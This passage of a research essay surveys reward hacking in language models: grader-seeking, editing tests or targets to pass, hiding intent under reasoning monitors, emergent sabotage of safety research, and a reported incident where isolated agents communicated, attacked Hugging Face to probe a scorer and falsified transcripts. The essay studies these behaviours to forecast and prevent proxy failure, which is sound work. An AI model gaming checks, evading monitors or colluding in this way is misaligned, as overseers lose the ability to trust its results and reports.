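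The tendency also varies between models. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested five models in four scenarios and found that o3 hacked by far the most, often against instructions, while Claude Opus 4 hacked less than the slightly older Claude 3.7. These models are now old, but the behaviour also appears in newer ones. Rogero cites a METR finding from early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack about 80% of the time on tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

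### What a model learns from a successful hack

If exploiting an evaluator were only a habit, rewarding it in training should produce more of the same exploit and little else. Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). It took models from pretraining through to reinforcement learning on coding tasks from its own production training, where the models could discover hacks, and then examined their behaviour elsewhere.

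According to Rogero's summary, learning to hack "drastically increased" other bad behaviour, including deception, disruption of monitors and sabotage of safety research. Later training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a follow-up by Golechha, Black and Bloom from the UK AI Security Institute, found some of the same misalignment in training environments that weren't Anthropic's.

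The models that sabotaged safety research seem to have learned something general about how to behave, which is closer to the rival goal in Garrabrant's definition than anything in the earlier experiments. A narrow habit of passing tests dishonestly doesn't explain the sabotage, and reward-seeking doesn't explain it very well, since the sabotage earns no obvious reward.

The remedy that worked best, *inoculation prompting*, supports this reading. The developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model can still hack and earn reward for it, but it misbehaves much less in other ways. A plot of proxy score against gold reward could look identical with and without the prompt, because the difference is in the model's behaviour on other tasks. Rogero cautions that researchers don't understand well why the method works and have found gaps in it.

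### Can anyone read motives off a model's text?

Much of the evidence for deliberate exploitation comes from the reasoning models write before they act. Rogero quotes OpenAI models in training that considered how to get around a check and then wrote "Let's hack". In Kunvar Thaman's benchmark, 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale for the exploit.

One objection is that such text may not drive the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues accept much of this. They think a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and that written reasoning often doesn't closely match what the model does next. Developers can also accidentally make the text less informative. Rogero reports that when developers base part of the reward on a monitor's verdict on the reasoning, models may learn to hide their intentions and keep hacking.

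The objection is weaker for exploits that require a lot of reasoning. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests in which models received clues to the answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect this from the reasoning. A model's reasoning is therefore worth reading for signs of complicated exploits, provided that nobody has trained the reasoning to look innocent, though simple exploits may leave no trace there.

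Some people who work closely with these models doubt that they have such a goal. In an exchange in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant says that it is easy to get Anthropic's Claude Opus to understand that its users dislike work that merely looks successful, but nearly impossible to get it to act on this. The participant argues that Opus should change its behaviour if it were trying to satisfy its user, or even to fool a dumb judge, and concludes that it is obeying "an overpowering urge". The reply is that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and it cites an experiment that doesn't depend on what the models write.

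### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The experiment, by Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, is based on the idea that a reward-seeker should behave differently if it comes to believe that the grader rewards something else. Telling the model this in a prompt isn't reliable, because models don't always believe such claims, so the researchers fine-tuned models on invented papers, news articles and textbooks that treated the new belief as fact.

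One such belief was that graders reward a particular style of Python code. A model that switched to this style might be seeking reward, but it might also have inferred that users like the style. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority. They trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a feature f and the other authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred its opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

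grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers its opposite)

A model that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 points, one that ignores both authorities has a gap of 0, and one that always sides with the other authority has a gap of −100. If a model favors f regardless of the authorities, both rates go up and the preference cancels out of the gap.

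Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints from a training run of o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader grew during training, but the gap stayed small when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other. One test of honesty showed the same change. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Its belief about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task heavily influenced whether the late checkpoint kept its promise, but made little difference for the early checkpoint.

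The researchers also checked the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to reward hack. Its gap on one style of code was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had developed a weaker tendency to hack showed a much smaller change.

This is the best evidence that the third case exists, since a habit would not reverse when the model's beliefs about the grader do. But a gap of 33 in an unmodified model means a moderate preference for the grader's side isn't enough to mark a model as a hacker. The measure also doesn't distinguish a system that values reward for its own sake from one that uses reward as a means, so it cannot identify Garrabrant's adversary. The o3 checkpoints also predate safety training. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning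 About Reward* thinks the biggest open question is how far the later training undid the tendency and how far it only masked it, but is confident that the training did not undo it completely.

Højmark and colleagues cite related findings that Anthropic has published about its own models. A monitor that reads a model's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of the reinforcement learning episodes sampled for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that the later Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether its environment was exploitable, and that this could affect its behavior.

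### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

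Seeking information about scoring is one of the clearer signs of reward-seeking, and the agents did it on a very large scale. How they used the information is even stronger evidence. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they worked hard to get past this check, although METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented one. The agents were responding to the evaluator they imagined, much like the models in Højmark and colleagues' experiment. A habit tied to one particular flaw can't explain this, although training on other tasks might have given the agents a general habit of investigating scorers.

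The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks, which were in the benchmark by mistake. This fits the suggestion in *Some Comments* that deception begins once it is easier than success. It also makes the incident weaker evidence about agents whose tasks are feasible. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part.

None of the simple accounts explains why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is strange behaviour for a system that optimises only its own score. Manheim and Garrabrant's models have one agent and one regulator, so they don't cover cooperation among agents. *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* had already criticised their account of the adversarial effect as incomplete and too focused on the case of one agent and one regulator.

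The objection about text applies here too. METR relied heavily on the agents' messages and written reasoning, and it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. But the case for reward-seeking also rests on what the agents did, because hundreds of them spent days working on the scorer.

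Under Gao and colleagues' definition this was plainly adversarial, since the agents set out to manipulate the proxy. It was also a normal cobra effect, because the evaluation gave them a reason to raise a score and they tried to raise it through things OpenAI had treated as fixed. Whether it meets Garrabrant's definition is less clear. METR's conclusion about the motive suggests that the agents wanted to pass, but does not imply that they had a further goal that passing would serve.

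### Whether the scaling laws broke

Gao and colleagues thought their formulas might break down if models could manipulate their evaluators, which models can now do. They also said that sudden changes in behaviour might interrupt the trends. The incidents don't test either possibility, because nobody involved measured a gold reward against the KL divergence from a base policy.

The formulas will probably fail, at least for a model that already exploits its evaluator often. Suppose that a base policy does so in 25% of its outputs, about the rate EleutherAI found for GPT-OSS, and that these outputs always outscore honest ones. Best-of-n then returns an exploit 68% of the time with 4 draws and 99% of the time with 16. The gold reward is nearly level after 16 draws, or about 1.8 nats, because almost every selected output is already an exploit. The best-of-n law, d(α − βd), can't describe this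 curve because under it the gold reward falls ever faster once it starts to fall.

A more capable model won't necessarily depart further from the formulas. Rogero cites studies with conflicting results on whether more capable models hack more often, although their exploits have clearly become more sophisticated. Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies can peak sooner, but the cause is unknown, so this finding doesn't settle the question.

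The formulas could also fit the data and still mislead. An AI planning a treacherous turn would have an incentive to earn both a high gold reward and a high proxy score throughout training. A developer could fit α and β accurately to the resulting reward curve and learn nothing about what the AI would do afterwards.

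## Whether the effects predict which proxy fails first

This question has two versions, and answering one doesn't answer the other. The first is in what order the four effects appear as a developer optimises a single proxy harder. The second is which proxy would stop tracking the goal first if a developer optimised a reward model, an AI judge and a test suite equally hard.

### The order the taxonomy suggests

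*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) says that, roughly, as optimisation of a single proxy increases, regressional effects appear first, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial effects. Regressional loss begins at once, and extremal loss begins when optimisation reaches unfamiliar cases. Adversarial loss comes last, partly because an adversary has reason to behave until testing is over, and partly because a weak search is unlikely to produce an adversary at all. The place of causal failure in this order is doubtful, because under Garrabrant's sampling rule it can't occur in best-of-n, however many samples are drawn.

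Demski and Garrabrant also think extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure, much as extrapolation is harder than interpolation. Someone who knows how noisy a proxy is can estimate the regressional loss in advance, but a proxy that is about to break down may show no sign of it under mild optimisation. For the extremal case, they offer an upper limit on the error under quantilisation. If the outputs come from a trusted source with an average error of at most c, and one picks from the top fraction f of them, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With c = 0.01, the limit is 0.1 for the top tenth and 10 for the top thousandth. A developer can use this limit to judge how large the error could get, but not to predict whether or when it will get that large.

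### Sudden failures in small agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave early evidence of such surprises in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained small networks, very unlike today's language models, to control simulated traffic, set pandemic restrictions, dose insulin and play the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these tasks and made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging the networks a hundredfold or more. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some size.

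In one traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the goal was mainly short commutes. Smaller neural networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car before it could merge, so the cars already on the motorway, which were more numerous, kept up their speed. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the stopped car's passengers were stuck.

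Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have revealed this, so the result supports Demski and Garrabrant's point about anticipation. It supports their order less well, because the failure could be called extremal, since behaviour changed at a threshold, or causal, since the agent raised speed in a way that didn't shorten commutes. Pan and colleagues also found that capability has more than one dimension. They list as harmless a Riverraid reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, yet training on it for longer eventually lowered the true reward.

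The paper's classification of proxy rewards predicted failure somewhat better than correlation did. Most of the nine proxies correlated strongly with the true reward, but hacking still occurred. Three of the four that replaced one measure with another failed, compared with one of the four that used the right measures with the wrong weights. The ninth, which monitored only part of the road network, also failed. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule.

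### When language models start to exploit a test

If adversarial failure came last, tampering with an evaluator should appear only in the most capable models. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task that makes such tampering easy to check for. The model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. It writes its answer into one file, and a second file contains the test. The proxy is whether the test passes, and the true reward is whether the expression solves the original problem. A model can therefore edit the test or the target to pass without solving that problem.

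Two of eight open models trained with reinforcement learning on this proxy learned to cheat. One, with only 3 billion parameters, changed the target to a number it could reach. Several larger models got better at arithmetic instead. Changing the target is a normal cobra effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, and so adversarial, but it required neither a rival goal nor much ability.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the six models that had not cheated, using about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the test, including the 1.2% in which o4-mini had cheated. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two of the six, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B overrode the test almost every time, whereas the 3-billion-parameter model had always changed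 the problem. This suggests that the examples taught a particular method as well as a general tendency to cheat.

Among models shown 2,000 examples each, those that saw 10% or 20% cheating began to cheat sooner in reinforcement learning than those that saw 5%. The proportion of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B cheated less than 20% of the time after seeing nearly 190 cheating solutions among 15,600, but about 80% of the time after seeing 100 among 2,000. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same task with 10% cheating demonstrations and also found that models trained with plain reinforcement learning on the proxy quickly learned the exploit.

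So the timing depends heavily on what the model already tends to do. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a mathematical account of why. They consider a verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. If there is only one answer of each kind (correct, hack and rejected) and training can adjust each independently, their formula reduces to

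rate of change of log( q/(1 − q) ) = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

If a network could adjust each answer independently, hacks would gain on correct answers only when they already made up more than half of what the verifier accepts. Real networks can't do this, and hacks can take over from a much smaller share if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour hacks even more.

In one simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share, q. Correctness improved when q was 0.1, improved and then declined when q was 0.3, and declined from the start when q was 0.5. The same kind of flaw can therefore appear immediately, late or not at all, depending on the policy. This means a proxy has no fixed order of effects that holds for every model trained on it.

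### What each view would measure

To rank proxies by how soon they are likely to fail, a developer needs something to measure before training. The explanations in earlier sections suggest four measures, which don't all give the same ranking.

| Measurement | Learned reward model | AI judge with a rubric | Test suite | Likely first to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the goal on ordinary outputs | Moderate, as annotators often disagree | Varies with the judge and the rubric | High if the tests are thorough | Reward model or weak judge |
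| Tails of the error | Scores may have no practical ceiling | Limited by the rubric's scale | Limited to a wrong pass or fail | Reward model |
| Base policy's chance of producing an exploit | Often high, as with long answers and lists | High for some biases, near zero for others | Low, unless the model has learned to cheat | Reward model or judge |
| Optimiser's knowledge of the evaluator | Usually sees only the scores | May know the rubric, and the judge reads its text | May be able to read the tests, or even edit them | Test suite |

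Correlation matters mainly for regressional loss, and tails matter for the heavy-tailed form of that loss. The base policy's chance of producing an exploit matters for extremal and causal failures, and knowledge of the evaluator matters for adversarial ones. But the taxonomy doesn't indicate which row to follow when the rows conflict. The entries also describe typical cases, and a careless test suite can be less accurate than a good judge.

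A fair comparison also requires putting each proxy under equal optimisation pressure, which is difficult to define. As noted earlier, KL divergence doesn't provide a common scale across methods. Holding the optimiser and the number of training steps fixed is better, but a proxy that gives every output the same score still exerts no pressure, so a proxy can appear to last longer only because the model has stopped learning from it.

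### Flawed verifiers under one optimiser

To compare verifier flaws, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models to add and subtract long decimals and introduced one flaw at a time into an otherwise perfect verifier. The table gives the models' accuracy after training.

| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
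| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors were very common but did little harm, while the flaw that destroyed performance was initially rare. Accuracy on ordinary outputs is therefore a poor way to rank these verifiers. In another test, the researchers halved the range of near-misses that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The verifier became more accurate, but training results were worse, probably because the errors all pushed the model in the same direction. Error tails don't help with the ranking either, because every verifier here gives a score of 0 or 1.

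A better predictor combined how often the base policy already produces the trigger, meaning whatever wins the undeserved reward, with whether outputs containing the trigger are better or worse than average. Egashira and colleagues call the second measurement the trigger's *conditional advantage*. They used 51 three-word phrases as triggers, one per training run. Phrases found mostly in bad answers led to collapse if they were common and died out if they were rare. Phrases found mostly in good answers tended to leave accuracy stuck at a middling level. Accuracy ended at 2% when the trigger was "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of outputs, and at 89% when it was "let me verify", which appeared in 5.9% and had almost the same negative conditional advantage.

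Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar with AI judges. They trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions (on VerInstruct) or answer health questions (on HealthBench), with a judge scoring each answer against a rubric. In each run they added a bonus for one irrelevant feature. They then calculated the ratio of the feature's odds in successful answers to its odds in unsuccessful ones over the first 60 training steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature tended to accompany success.

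| Task | Feature the judge overrated | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, features with a higher ratio led to earlier hacking. The order would match in both tasks by chance one time in 36. Across tasks the match was weaker, because the feature with the highest ratio was the third to cause hacking. In two further runs hacking never began, perhaps because the model rarely produced the feature. Wang and colleagues identified this relationship after seeing the results, but they could have calculated the ratio at step 60, before hacking had started in any run.

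These two experiments suggest that the first flaw a model exploits need not be the most damaging. A feature that accompanies good answers spreads early because training rewards it along with the answers. In Egashira and colleagues' runs, such features did less harm than features common in bad answers. Anyone forecasting which proxy fails first therefore has to specify whether "first" refers to the start of hacking or to a fall in the true reward.

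Judge accuracy does matter when the gap between judges is large. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of reference judges 76% to 82% of the time, with GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed 92% of the time. Early in training on medical questions under the weaker judge, about 39% of the rubric points the model newly gained were undeserved. By the end, that share had risen by about 25 percentage points for models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

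*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the stronger judge showed no such trend. But judges working without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The stronger judge applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric was a poor proxy, and measuring how accurately a judge applies a rubric cannot reveal that problem.

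Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies as a whole that a verifier's error rate matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce its errors. In one study they cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was at the start, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But in others, a much more accurate verifier improved training by only 0.8 points, and a checklist judge trained better policies than more accurate reward models did.

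### The closest thing to an advance forecast

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) came closest to ranking proxies before training. In its task, a model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, citing which of ten features decided the outcome. A program can calculate every minimal set of features sufficient for the decision, so the true reward is exact. The researchers degraded this reward in seven ways and trained Qwen3-4B against each version.

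Before training, they could test each verifier on prepared explanations and measure its *selection error*, which is how often it prefers the worse of two. They also recorded whether it tended to score explanations too high or too low. Neither measurement requires a policy. A short trial run then shows how often the verifier gives all of a model's attempts the same score, in which case the training step teaches nothing. On the original runs, they fitted

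damage = β × selection error × share of steps that taught anything

where damage is the true reward lost compared with training on the exact reward. The coefficient β was 1.81 for verifiers that scored too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low.

Selection error alone gives the wrong ranking, which the last factor corrects. A verifier that checked only whether the model named the right decision had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance. But it soon gave every attempt the maximum score, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The true reward fell only from 0.731 to 0.714. A verifier that checked whether the cited features were sufficient had a lower selection error, 0.208, but did more harm, reducing the true reward to 0.667 in one run and 0.639 in another. The model had learned to cite nearly every feature because the verifier did not penalize irrelevant ones.

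The researchers used an AI judge to test the method against their intuition. They informally expected hacking because the judge's early scores were too generous, but its selection error was only 0.090. The true reward ended at 0.865, about the same as with the exact reward. They did only one run with this judge.

Arunkumar and colleagues calculated the selection errors in their formula after the original runs, so its fit to those runs is retrospective. They then repeated the experiment with different software and hardware and two base models, recording their predictions beforehand. The same kinds of failure appeared, but the amount of damage differed. Damage from the sufficiency verifier was 0.218 in the original runs and ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the ten new ones.

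The order of the two most exploitable verifiers didn't carry over either. The second checked that the explanation included the true reasons, again without penalising extra ones. It did less damage than the sufficiency verifier in the original runs (about 0.18 against 0.22) but more in a matched pair of new runs (0.122 against 0.083), and neither gap is large compared with its uncertainty. The audit could be used to separate dangerous verifiers from harmless ones, but not to reliably rank two dangerous ones.

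### Does the ranking reverse for more capable models?

The table of measurements suggests the hypothesis that test suites should outlast learned judges when the optimiser is weak, because tests contain little noise. But the tests might fail first against a capable agent, which could find a way around them before it found a serious flaw in the judge.

Tests should do well under best-of-n for a mathematical reason. If several outputs pass, best-of-n picks one of them at random, so more draws raise the chance that something passes but don't change the average quality of what passes. If passing outputs are better on average than failing ones, the true reward can therefore only rise and level off. Suppose a model solves a task honestly 40% of the time, cheats its way past the tests 10% of the time and otherwise fails. The chance of getting an honest solution rises from 40% with one draw towards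 80% with many. A judge with a finer scale also ranks the good answers against each other, so more draws can eventually lead it to pick an overrated one.

The evidence for weak optimisers mostly agrees. Gupta and Joshi report that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematics answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, and that their usual mistake is to reject correct answers. In a study of incomplete coding tests, the errors raised the training reward but didn't affect accuracy on other problems, and they didn't become more common over 800 steps. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based verifiers were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers but more vulnerable to hacking during training. It also found that rules rejected more correct answers as policies improved, so tests and rules aren't perfectly reliable with stronger models, even without gaming.

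Reinforcement learning changes the argument for tests, because it can increase the share of passing outputs that are exploits. In Moya and colleagues' formula, this share, q, depends on how common exploits are relative to honest passes. An agent that solves a task 40% of the time and tampers 1% of the time has a q of about 2%. On a task it solves only 0.5% of the time, the same rate of tampering gives a q of 67%. Greater capability can raise the rates of both solving and tampering, so whether tests become less safe depends on how hard the tasks are for the agent. This may be why the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident usually began looking for ways to cheat after receiving impossible tasks.

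Other results fit this account. In Countdown-Code, o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which models could overwrite their evaluator. Early attempts failed and the models stopped trying for a while, but hacking then returned, most readily when honest reward was scarce. One model ended up hacking 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems. The formula for independent answers can't explain everything, though, since the fine-tuned Countdown-Code models almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning. Training may have reinforced cheating on problems they couldn't solve, where it was the only way to pass, and the habit could then have spread to problems they could solve.

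Judges may also deteriorate against stronger models. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak generators but only 17% of those from strong ones. The ranking would reverse only if tests deteriorated faster than judges. No study has trained the same range of policies against both, and Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of the verifiers used for agents.

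A model's access probably matters as much as its capability. Both exploits in Countdown-Code require the model to edit files, so a developer could block them by running a protected copy of the same tests on the original problem. Whether the test suite is the first proxy to fail or the last could therefore depend on file permissions.

Egashira and colleagues did observe a reversal, though it was between two flaws in one verifier rather than between a judge and a test suite. For the base models, rewarding the word "python" was disastrous, while accepting near-misses only limited accuracy. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, rewarding "python" was harmless because the model never wrote the word. Accepting near-misses made its performance collapse unless the tolerance was extremely tight, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers.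 A ranking of flaws measured on one model may therefore be wrong for another.

### A study that would forecast the order

Nobody appears to have used the four effects to forecast which of several proxies would fail first. The successful forecasts have been narrower. Lyu, Zhao and Qin identified which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit first, and Arunkumar and colleagues predicted the type of failure in their replication.

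A proper test would need several proxies for one task, such as programming, and an independent measure of success. The proxies could include a learned reward model, a weak and a strong judge using the same rubric, and two versions of a test suite, one protected and one the model could edit. Hidden tests and human review of a sample of programs would provide the independent measure. That measure is essential because Moya and colleagues proved that the prompts, outputs and verifier scores recorded during training aren't enough to determine whether accepted answers are wrong.

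Before training, the researchers would publish one ranking for each row of the table of measurements. They could estimate correlation and error tails from the base policy's outputs. To find exploits, they could search for wrong answers that each evaluator accepts, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes, then measure how often the base policy produces them and whether they accompany success. Supporters of the taxonomy would add their own ranking and state which effect they expected to break each proxy. They would also have to name the remedy that should delay each failure, so that nobody could choose the effect after seeing the results.

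The researchers would then train against each proxy with the same optimiser, starting from the same base policy and using several random seeds. A proxy would count as having failed once its gold reward had dropped from its peak by a preset amount. The researchers would separately record when hacking began and how many steps had taught the model anything. Five proxies can fail in 120 possible orders, so a correct forecast of the order would be hard to attribute to luck.

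Repeating the experiment with a weaker and a stronger policy, on both easy and hard problems, would test what causes the reversal. If the cause is capability alone, the editable tests should fail earlier for the stronger policy at both difficulty levels. If the reversal depends more on how rarely the policy succeeds honestly, the tests should fail early on hard problems and last much longer on easy ones, even for the stronger policy.
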